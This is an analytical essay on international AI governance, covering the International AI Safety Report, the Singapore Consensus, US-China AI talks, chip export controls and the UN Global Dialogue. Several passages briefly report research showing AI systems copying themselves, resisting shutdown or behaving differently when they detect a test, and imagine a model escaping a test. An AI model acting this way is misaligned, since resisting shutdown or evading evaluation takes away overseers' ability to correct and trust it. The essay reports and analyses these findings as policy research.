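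Even in 2025, the International AI Safety Report treated the global divide in AI research and development in fairly technical terms. Bengio and the other contributors wrote that this work was concentrated "in a few Western countries and China", and that much of the world could become more dependent on them. They attributed the divide in significant part to unequal access to very expensive computing power. That is true, but their summary does not mention that the United States also decides who may buy the best chips. It also groups China with the United States as countries that have what others lack, though Chinese officials would describe their position on chips differently.

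The overview of the 2026 edition describes the inequality mostly as a difference in how many people use AI. More than half the population uses it in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country could close that gap and still rely entirely on foreign models. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw came closer to development rights by calling "fair access to compute and data" essential, but he wrote this in a political foreword separate from the scientists' text.

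### Whose intentions, and how much risk

Song and colleagues define safe AI as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". Both Singapore editions also report that much current research uses "alignment" to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Engineers can work with that definition, and rivals can agree on it, because it leaves open whose intentions count. For example, a censorship system that deletes exactly the posts a government wants deleted would count as aligned.

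The 2026 contributors acknowledge that people often disagree about how AI should behave. They call this "fundamentally unsolvable", though they say accepted procedures such as voting can help. They also warn against "pluralism washing", meaning that technical methods for balancing different values can distract from deeper questions about power. Ferguson and Li made a similar point about development experts. The warning takes up one sentence in a document that consists mostly of technical methods.

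Risk thresholds raise the problem that the seismologists had in 1958. The 2025 Safety Report asks what "sensible risk thresholds" would be, in a list of questions that research could help answer. The 2026 Consensus asks researchers to develop thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities pose unacceptable risks. What counts as sensible or unacceptable is partly a political choice, as it was with the Beijing red lines. Even under a rule against recommending policy, this choice remains in the text as a research question.

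The Safety Report summarizes the benefits and dangers of open-weight models without advising anyone whether to publish them. Its 2026 summary notes that these models are especially useful to people with fewer resources. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says more about the politics. It estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and it says that open models spread power more widely and that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of it.

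They then call managing the misuse of open models a shared international interest, which is true for some of the methods they recommend. In one experiment they cite, filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as methods applied after training did. Methods that try to make a finished model forget stop working after an attacker retrains the model for a few hundred steps. Fu Ying and Bengio could both support better filtering, since it makes publication less dangerous without forbidding it. The shared interest becomes doubtful when filtering fails and a developer has to withhold a model, because that would hurt Chinese companies more, since they publish the best open models.

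The 2025 Singapore Consensus called for research on how to stop harmful distillation of closed models, but the 2026 main report has no such passage. By the autumn, American and Chinese companies were in a bitter dispute over distillation. The passage may have been cut for space, but it is hard to see how contributors from Anthropic and Alibaba would have agreed on one.

### Disagreement on the record

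The 2025 International AI Safety Report states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They differ on how likely humans are to lose control of AI within several years: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others consider it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2025 Singapore Consensus quotes this passage in full and acknowledges "a lack of expert consensus".

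The second editions describe less disagreement. The 2026 Safety Report states in its introduction that "contributors differ on some points". Its executive summary reports that economists disagree about jobs but no longer describes the split over loss of control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also omits this split from its section on loss of control, and refers instead to "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems could soon behave like an invasive species on the internet.

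In the meantime, researchers had shown in controlled settings that AI systems could copy themselves or resist being shut down. But the Singapore Consensus says these results concern separate abilities and do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It cites nothing to suggest that experts now agree on how likely such a loss is. Its conclusion praises "productive points of discussion on some points of disagreement" without saying what the disagreements were, so a reader cannot tell whether Chinese and American participants were on different sides of any of them.

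The disagreements the two documents describe are mostly scientific. In the Safety Report, this is because the rules require the writers to explain disagreement among experts, not governments. Both documents therefore set the political dispute aside openly, but they call it only "policy", and readers must already know that this includes chip exports.

### Does silence on policy favour those who are ahead?

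The case against these limits is that silence helps those who already benefit from existing arrangements. AI companies now make most safety decisions voluntarily, and the United States decides who can buy advanced chips. If the most widely supported account of AI risk does not discuss these arrangements, governments are under less pressure to justify them. Countries without leading AI companies lose the most, because they have the least influence elsewhere.

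The 2026 Singapore Consensus supports part of this criticism. It states that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to prevent them, but that market incentives to do so had been too weak. More research would not have helped much in those cases. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) reports that Stephen Casper, who worked on both documents, made a similar point about open models at a Washington seminar, where he named risk management and governance among the main bottlenecks.

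The usual reply is that governments would not accept anything bolder, and the founding of the UN's scientific panel lends this some support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. Xu's article in the state-run *China Daily* also shows that a limited text can please Beijing. The article emphasizes China's contributions and notes that the Safety Report recommends no policies. Beijing would probably have been less pleased with a report that advised against publishing powerful models.

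The American withdrawal is a problem for this reply. The report kept to the rule and narrowed its scope, and the United States still declined to sign. Perhaps a franker report would have lost China's support too, but there is no way to check.

The reply is a better reason to leave out recommendations than to leave out description. Scientists can report what chip controls do to research in poorer countries, or how a licensing rule affects the release of models, without advising anyone to adopt or abolish either. The 2025 edition had chapters on market concentration and the research divide, and its panel included nominees of both the US and Chinese governments. This is good evidence that governments can tolerate more description than the 2026 edition contains.

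The Singapore Consensus also touches on policy. Its 2026 conclusion states that treating AI as a race between global powers is not in the interest of any nation's people, and it calls for policymakers to set up systems through which leading developers report on their work. People from OpenAI and Huawei contributed to the document, although only as individuals.

### The comparison with the climate panel

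*The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration, but it gives governments less control over its text. Government delegates approve each IPCC summary for policymakers line by line, with scientists present to make sure the wording still matches the full report. In the Safety Report, the governments' nominees comment on the text, and Bengio decides what it says.

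Line-by-line approval is slow, and it gives every delegation a chance to weaken a sentence it dislikes. But it makes governments discover what they disagree about, and a government that has approved each sentence cannot easily disown the result. Bengio's procedure prevents governments from deleting findings and is fast enough to allow updates between editions, which matters in a field that changes within months. Under his procedure, though, no government has committed itself to anything, and any government can leave without explaining which finding it rejects.

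The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something in between for the UN panel. An advisory council would try to approve each report by consensus, but two-thirds of its members could amend or approve the text. No single country could block a sentence about chips or open models. But the United States or China might often be outvoted, and the United States has already left a panel where it could not be outvoted.

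## US–China talks on AI and security, unofficial and official

The Singapore Consensus leaves policy out so that scientists can agree on research, but other unofficial meetings discuss policy directly. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials and security experts to discuss AI and national security. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), recorded at a UN conference, the American member R. David Edelman said that the two governments do not trust each other on AI and that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" instead. Pugwash's founders had claimed that scientists could suspend their national loyalties for a few days, but Edelman made no such claim in the podcast.

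The two governments have also discussed AI officially, first in Geneva in May 2024 and again in 2026. These talks are a harder test of technical framing than a meeting of scientists, because the governments also decide who may buy advanced chips.

### What the unofficial talks produce

Edelman's group mainly discusses how to keep AI from starting a war that neither country wants. It also considers how terrorists and criminals could use AI in biology and hacking, which worries both governments. Members look for policies the two sides might agree on, and governments can then adopt the ideas or deny any connection with them. One of Edelman's arguments for this work is that officials rarely have a hundred hours for a dialogue or time to write fifty pages on each part of a problem, so they rely on outsiders who do.

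After seven years of meetings, neither Edelman nor Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, credited the dialogue with a particular policy. Hass said that some rounds had seemed to make no progress and others had moved forward suddenly.

Some participants in Track II talks claim more. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with two American members of a series on military AI, which met in the same week as the official talks in Geneva. The group worked for a time on shared definitions. One of the two members, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, recalled that the two sides had been talking past each other about lethal autonomous weapons and understood the difference only after both had written down their definitions.

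The Chinese participants at first preferred to discuss broad principles. The Americans responded with scenarios, including one in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. Participants soon saw that in a tense moment nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. So the group moved on to standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents. These technical questions fit Emery's rule because they lie close to what the two armed forces fear about each other.

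The conflict still came up when the group discussed acceptable error rates. A Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 percent and asked whether the consequence of an error would be "one dead American." The American who told the story thought this might have been a joke, but it shows that discussing a technical quantity does little to exclude the question of whose lives are at risk.

The American members met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards. One member told DefenseScoop anonymously that without Track II talks, AI would probably not have been among the results of the summit between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Shanahan similarly said that only years of quiet Track II dialogue had made it possible for Biden and Xi to affirm, in November 2024,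 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both people were praising their own work, and neither could know what the leaders would have done without it.

Sarah Beran is a better witness because she was in government at the time, as the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. China cut off military talks in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Beran told NPR that the administration used Track II meetings to float ideas for resuming the talks, then negotiated through official channels. Biden and Xi agreed to resume them in 2023. The administration used unofficial talks to get something it already wanted, which is less than Haas's theory predicts.

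Such talks are now common. The former American diplomat Kimmel, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, reported that Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. That count does not measure their influence. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in one on economics and AI, told NPR that they can gain time and do preparatory work but cannot make up for a lack of political leadership.

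### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at their 2023 summit that officials should discuss the risks of AI. The delegations met in Geneva six months later, apparently with different expectations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and that the discussion veered into politics and trade.

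A technical agenda fails quickly when each delegation can raise its own subject but has not brought the people to deal with the other's. The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 could at least settle some of their disputes by looking at measurements. In 2024, an American who knew how to test a model had no authority to offer China chips, and a Chinese diplomat could not say much about testing models.

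China may also have had a reason to reject the separation of safety from chips. MacCarthy and Schonander, who support keeping the two apart, say export controls aim to limit the capabilities of Chinese AI models. A safety dialogue about dangerous capabilities can look like another attempt to limit them. If Chinese officials suspected this, asking about the controls was both a demand for chips and a way to find out what the Americans wanted from the talks.

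Hass has a simpler explanation, that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the result. He called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". The later American accounts give this some support, because they differ even on the subject of the meeting. Singer describes a conversation about extreme risks, while MacCarthy and Schonander describe one about military applications. The Track II meeting in Thailand also suggests that Chinese experts would discuss testing in detail once the participants had spent several years working out what they meant.

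But preparation could not have removed the disagreement. China's choice of delegation suggests that it wanted to discuss trade restrictions, and diplomats would have discovered this sooner if they had compared agendas in advance. Singer notes that the Americans rejected the idea of "chips for safety" in 2024, so they would still have refused to bargain over chips. Better preparation probably would have spared both sides the surprise, and it might have led to a narrower meeting or to none.

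*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, attributes the nuclear statement of November 2024 to the Geneva meeting, whereas Shanahan credits Track II. China agreed to the statement while the export controls were still in force, so lifting them was not a condition for every agreement on AI. But the statement required little sacrifice. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government favored the restraint for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. The statement therefore does not show whether China would make a significant sacrifice for AI safety without getting anything on chips.

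These accounts of Geneva all come from Americans. A Chinese official might say the American delegation was the one that brought nobody who could discuss the main problem.

### The official talks of 2026

The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The model gave both governments a reason to talk about AI-enabled hacking. It also gave China a new complaint about access, because Anthropic's group of selected partners grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries without including any from China, and the company's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the model.

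| 2026 | Who met | What they announced on AI | Chips and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May, Beijing | Presidents Trump and Xi | An official dialogue on AI | Chips that Washington had licensed for sale were still not shipping in September |
| 20 September, New York | Vice-Premier He Lifeng; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer | A first exchange on AI, during trade talks | Washington was threatening sanctions over distillation |
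| 23–25 September, Washington | Trump and Xi | A further exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents | Absent from China's list of results |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | Washington had tightened chip controls three days earlier |

In May the two sides announced little beyond their intention to talk. The Chinese foreign ministry gave no details of the scope, while Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Just before the talks began, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the May summit had led to no signed agreement on AI.

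Economic officials led the first exchange. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names only He, Bessent and Greer, who were in New York for trade consultations. China's commerce ministry then described the exchange as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In 2024 one side had sent technical experts and the other foreign-policy officials, but this time both sent trade negotiators. Technical staff may well have attended, though neither report mentions any.

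Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The seventh is a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list still uses "AI". The difference is probably harmless, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but it is odd that the two governments publicly use different terms when the White House says they agreed on one.

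Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Like Edelman, he acknowledged the rivalry but still argued for talks.

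Chips were not on that agenda, but on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. After the summit Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the summit brought no breakthrough on the chip controls.

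Export controls are therefore off the published agenda, but the officials who run the AI talks handle trade disputes too. China's commerce ministry, which speaks for China on the talks, also drafted the country's export controls on AI models. A negotiator who is unhappy about chips can postpone the discussion of testing methods without saying that chips are the reason. One advantage is that these officials have more power to settle a dispute over chips than a delegation of AI researchers would.

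The leaders' agreements in Shenzhen are vague. Trump told NBC that both sides favoured at least minimum guardrails, but that "we didn't get into the definition". Bessent described the military agreement in two ways in one interview, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, but the second probably would not. Two governments could therefore both endorse human control and build quite different weapons.

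AsiaOne's report does not mention a separate session of experts in Shenzhen. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings event in October, the American analyst Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment think tank hoped the governments would agree in November to turn the talks into a regular, structured dialogue. His fellow panellist Kyle Chan thought this feasible, and added that official talks matter because, unlike unofficial ones, they show Chinese participants that their leaders approve.

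### Should chips be part of the bargain?

Many American supporters of the official talks want to keep export controls out of them. Singer rejects any deal in which the United States eases the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Kimmel would leave the controls to economic channels, where the two governments already discuss them. MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude from the talks China's access to the best American models and its policy of publishing its own. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making concessions.

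In what Sheehan calls a "parallel" approach, each country works on AI safety for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. The argument for this approach is that each country has its own interest in safety. If Chinese officials believe that a model could help terrorists make a pathogen, they have reason to test for that danger whatever the United States does about chips. Any concession Washington made in return would be for something China wanted anyway. Singer thinks the approach has become more realistic since 2024, because Chinese institutions now invest more in safety. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for extreme risks, a co-founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his own company's.

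MacCarthy and Schonander openly set the dispute aside. They also say American officials should not use the safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models or to press China to stop publishing them. But the dispute continues even when negotiators set it aside. The United States tightened its controls in November, while the safety talks were under way, and nothing in the proposed arrangement would have discouraged it from doing so.

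One of their exclusions also works against safety. They accept that access to the latest American models might help Chinese institutions defend their computers, but consider the idea too toxic in American politics to discuss. Whether a model would help a hospital find its security weaknesses is as technical a question as most of those they want on the agenda. Leaving it out for political reasons may be prudent, but it means that the limits of the "technical" agenda partly reflect what Washington will not consider.

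The evidence that the Chinese side wants export controls lifted comes mainly from accounts of the 2024 meeting. In May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue* collected the views of Chinese experts, who asked for something different. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on testing and incident reports, but said China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Cai also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange. These objections would remain even if the United States sold China every chip it wanted.

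It is also uncertain how useful the chips are as a bargaining counter. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. He had an interest in making the controls look painless, but if he was right, permission to buy more H200s would not win much from China on safety. China might still bargain for better chips, or for clarity about what Washington will restrict next.

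Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Edelman's Chinese counterpart on stage in Geneva, makes this last kind of demand. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that experts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and in Track II meetings already discuss many of the technical issues, so the main obstacles are "less technical than political". She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, to stop framing every development in AI as part of the rivalry, and to shield scientists from political consequences for taking part in exchanges. She does not ask the United States to lift its existing controls first.

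Xiao also criticizes Beijing. She writes that it has called for technical talks free of politics but has not published a clear agenda, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics. Her account helps explain the disagreement at the 2024 Geneva meeting. Both governments say they want technical talks, but the Americans thought the Chinese had made the meeting political by raising export controls, while in Beijing's view the controls had already made AI political.

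Her argument needs qualifying because experts can discuss a problem for years without solving it. Singer describes tests for extreme risks in both countries as immature and mostly unstandardized, and Sheehan points out that some models behave differently when they detect a test. But several of the steps she recommends do not depend on better science. For example, governments could name emergency contacts for AI incidents now if they wanted to.

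In November the United States did what Xiao had asked both governments to avoid when it announced new chip restrictions three days before the summit. Xi met Trump anyway, so talks can evidently take place without such restraint. Xiao had claimed only that meaningful progress would depend on it, and the summit's vague results are consistent with that claim, but they are equally consistent with Trump's own views. BigGo Finance quotes him saying on the day of the summit that he opposes strong AI regulations and would not allow them. That opposition would have limited the agreement even if the Commerce Department had delayed the restrictions.

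The two positions are closer on particular measures than they sound. Separating safety from chips works well for things each country would do anyway, such as testing its own models, but badly when a safety measure requires a government to reveal something its rival could use. If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test while running on rented chips in a data centre abroad, a prompt warning would help American companies protect themselves, but it would also reveal to the Commerce Department where Chinese developers were finding computing power. China would then have a reason to delay the warning or leave out the location.

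The United States could remove that reason without lifting its export controls by promising not to use incident reports to enforce them. Negotiators would have to discuss the controls to agree on such a promise, but they would not have to settle the larger dispute over chips. China would need to trust the promise, which would be difficult. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking for competitive advantage. Kimmel recalls that the agreement did not last, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

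The incident channel may face this difficulty soon, and it also has more basic problems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed two days before the summit that no public statement identified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two countries' crisis phone line. According to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

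## The UN talks of 2026 and the claim to development rights

The United States and China discussed chips and AI risks in 2026 without the many countries that get their AI from one or the other. Those countries had a say that July at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. A Uruguayan delegate spoke there for the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and for China, which works with the bloc but does not consider itself a member. In their statement, they called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, gave the reason in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026): countries that cannot build or govern AI risk "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions", including systems trained on their own national data.

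These states fear that a rule can treat every country alike and still keep the poorer ones dependent, though few of them object to safe AI. If governments required an outside audit before anyone could offer a powerful model to the public, Google and Alibaba could pay for it. A university group in Nairobi that has adapted an open model for Kenyan hospitals might not be able to, and the hospitals would then buy a foreign product. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted to go further and make access to world markets depend on whether a country's rules meet a global standard. A country with few regulators could fail to meet that standard without having built anything dangerous.

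Dependence can also come from rules that other people wrote. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how European Union regulations spread to countries that had no part in drafting them, and how companies such as Google, OpenAI and Baidu set standards in practice. The Global Majority is their term for the marginalized countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. A supplier's government can also withhold a model. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain partnership, wanted reassurance about access after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Countries outside the partnership have even less reason to feel secure.

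The claim to development rights is stronger against some rules than others. A review that applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations would affect hardly any laboratory in a country with little computing power, and an engineered pathogen would kill people there too. Limits on publishing models would hurt these countries more, because downloading a model is often their only way to get one they can modify.

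They also want different things in return. The Group of 77 accepts transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias if they come with "concrete support" such as financing and technology transfer. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil society submission, proposes the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities from climate negotiations. Under it, all states share a duty, but those that did most to cause the problem and can best afford to fix it must do more.

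### From the 2024 resolution to Geneva

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. In July China led the second, on international cooperation in capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, institutions and equipment that AI requires. The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that each government supported the other's text, although Washington was already restricting China's access to chips, and that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions "complementary".

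Governments could agree on "capacity-building" so easily partly because it is a technical term. A government can support training courses and university exchanges for every country and still refuse to sell chips to some of them. So a technical framing can hide political disagreement in talks about development as well as in talks about safety.

China followed the resolution with a capacity-building plan later in 2024. In July 2025 it issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) headquartered in Shanghai. The World Internet Conference's expert report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes the action plan and China's earlier policy documents as balancing development with safety. The documents range from guidelines on loss of control to measures that promote industry.

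The same report criticizes "some countries" for seeking an advantage through export controls and "technological blockades", which it says make countries less able and willing to cooperate on safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work with Yi Zeng, who has also signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety that avoid the subject. Scientists can evidently discuss export controls in a text on AI safety when the host wants them to, though here the host was Chinese and the controls it criticized were mainly American.

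Resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in August 2025, created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel to inform it. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, had more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are not quite right to call the United States absent, but its delegation was junior for a meeting that drew more than 60 ministers.

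The Dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs instead of a negotiated text. In 2026 the chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They wrote that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop and govern AI, and that "access to relevant technologies and resources" is essential. They did not say who should provide the access or whether anyone may refuse it. The United Nations describes the summary as the chairs' own observations. It argues that countries can take part more equally when they do not have to negotiate, but this also meant that no government had to give anything up.

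On the second day, UN agencies presented an inventory of their capacity-building work. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, 66 UN bodies have 623 initiatives, only 87 of which involve more than one body. Software tools and research products, about 500 of each, far outnumber training and reports on results. Public institutions benefit most often. This resembles what Ferguson saw in Lesotho, where development projects mainly extended the bureaucracy. However, a ministry that cannot judge a contract for AI services does need help before it signs one.

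Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, complain more broadly that the Dialogue assumed more access to AI is good, and so avoided asking who profits when a risky technology spreads. They also found little discussion of war or domestic surveillance.

### What the consultation counted

Before the Dialogue, the organizers invited written views from governments, organizations and individuals, and received 1,532 submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues asked participants at a later meeting whether global bodies should prioritize capacity-building or safety.

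This ranking seems to be a tally of how many submitters in each group selected each theme, rather than a measure of how highly they ranked it. On the form, which appears in submissions from the OECD (2026) and others, submitters could select up to four of seven themes but were not asked to put them in order. ITU's announcement gives neither the numbers nor the method.

This kind of tally can make a small difference look like a conflict. If 90 of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 88 ticked safety, capacity-building would come first, but at least 78 governments would have ticked both. The real gap may be much larger, but without the counts, nobody can tell whether governments care less about safety than other groups do or only care more about capacity-building.

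The respondents also chose to take part, and the total counts a ministry and a private individual as one submission each. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the most. The result may partly reflect a split between governments and other people in the same countries, so it does not establish a split between rich countries that want safety and poor ones that want development.

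A tick for safety could also mean many things, because the theme "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" covers both a biased hiring tool and a model that escapes its developers. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted the Dialogue to move beyond "a narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and deal with harms that people in the Global South already experience. Another coalition, the Global South Alliance, asked for agreed "AI red lines" in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), using the same phrase as the scientists in Beijing. The scientists' red lines concern what a system can do, such as copying itself or helping to design weapons, while the alliance wants to ban uses that threaten human rights, democracy or well-being. Both groups could welcome a resolution that endorsed "red lines" without settling whether a government may use AI to watch its critics.

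The count does suggest a problem for agreements between experts. If most groups outside government put safety first, a meeting of scientists can agree on that priority without hearing from the people most likely to question it. Governments then have to pay for the tests and enforce the rules, and many will want support in return. The experts may be right about the danger and still leave the question of support unsettled. Haas expected experts to have the most influence while governments are unsure what they want, but the Group of 77 has already listed what it wants.

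Inviting more kinds of people would only partly help. When the AI safety institutes of several countries first met in November 2024, New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) argued that technical experts needed to work with civil society, universities and business. None of these groups can promise money on a finance ministry's behalf. Many also have trouble attending. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organization in Nairobi, told ITU that too much of the discussion takes place in Geneva, and CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* mentions a request for help with visas for participants from the Global South. Pugwash had similar trouble with travel documents in the 1960s.

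### The scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call, and an independent review narrowed the field. Resolution 79/325 allows no more than two members of the same nationality. The Secretary-General proposed the panel's full list of members and the General Assembly voted on it, whereas each government nominates its own adviser to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

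States fought over the panel before it had produced any findings. They settled for a vague resolution that confines the panel to non-military AI and requires its reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The limit to non-military AI helps explain why Aneja and Gupta heard so little about war. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. Since there were no findings to dispute, the objection must have been to the UN's role.

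The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July. Tanner and colleagues write that its chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. But the panel described who has power over AI, a subject that the 2026 edition of the Safety Report had mostly left to others. It found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also concluded that the divide between countries depends on whether they can influence how AI develops, not only on whether they can use it.

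Within a week, the Group of 77 cited the report as scientific confirmation of what developing countries had been saying. This was fair on the facts, but the figures do not establish that anyone owes these countries technology. An American official could accept every number and still reject the demand. The group seems to understand the difference, since in its statement it assigns scientific evidence to the panel and "political direction" to states. Washington contested the panel anyway, so a ban on recommendations does not keep scientists out of politics, but it did let them publish facts that one side found useful.

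The arrangement may not last. The United Nations calls the Dialogue annual and has scheduled the next one for May 2027 in New York. But participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe said the General Assembly had so far authorized only that one further session, while the panel has three years.

### Critics who want more work on safety

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) warn that if powerful states concentrate on the technical side of AI safety, they may overlook social and economic harms to which Africa is especially exposed. They mention altered audio clips that spread during Kenya's 2022 election, hate speech during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and police use of facial recognition in Uganda. They also list job losses and environmental harm from AI. The African Union's 2024 strategy covers a similar range of risks, including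 those to African values and indigenous knowledge.

But many of the problems that Segun and colleagues describe are technical. Meta's moderation software failed to catch violent posts in Ethiopia, and engineers can measure how well such software works in Amharic or Tigrinya. Segun and colleagues want standard tests in more than 25 African languages, an early-warning system and an African AI safety institute. They even group their risks under the headings of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which they call the gold standard. On these matters, they object more to experts having tested for other people's problems than to experts treating safety as technical. Scientists from the United States and China could correct the testing without settling any dispute between their governments.

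They could not correct dependence on foreign companies in this way. Segun and colleagues point to Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and to a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Testing a foreign system's accuracy does not settle whether a country should let a foreign company run it.

Some African researchers direct their criticism at African governments. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated each document on its coverage of development and of safety. All fourteen strategies scored high on development, but their safety scores varied widely.

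| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

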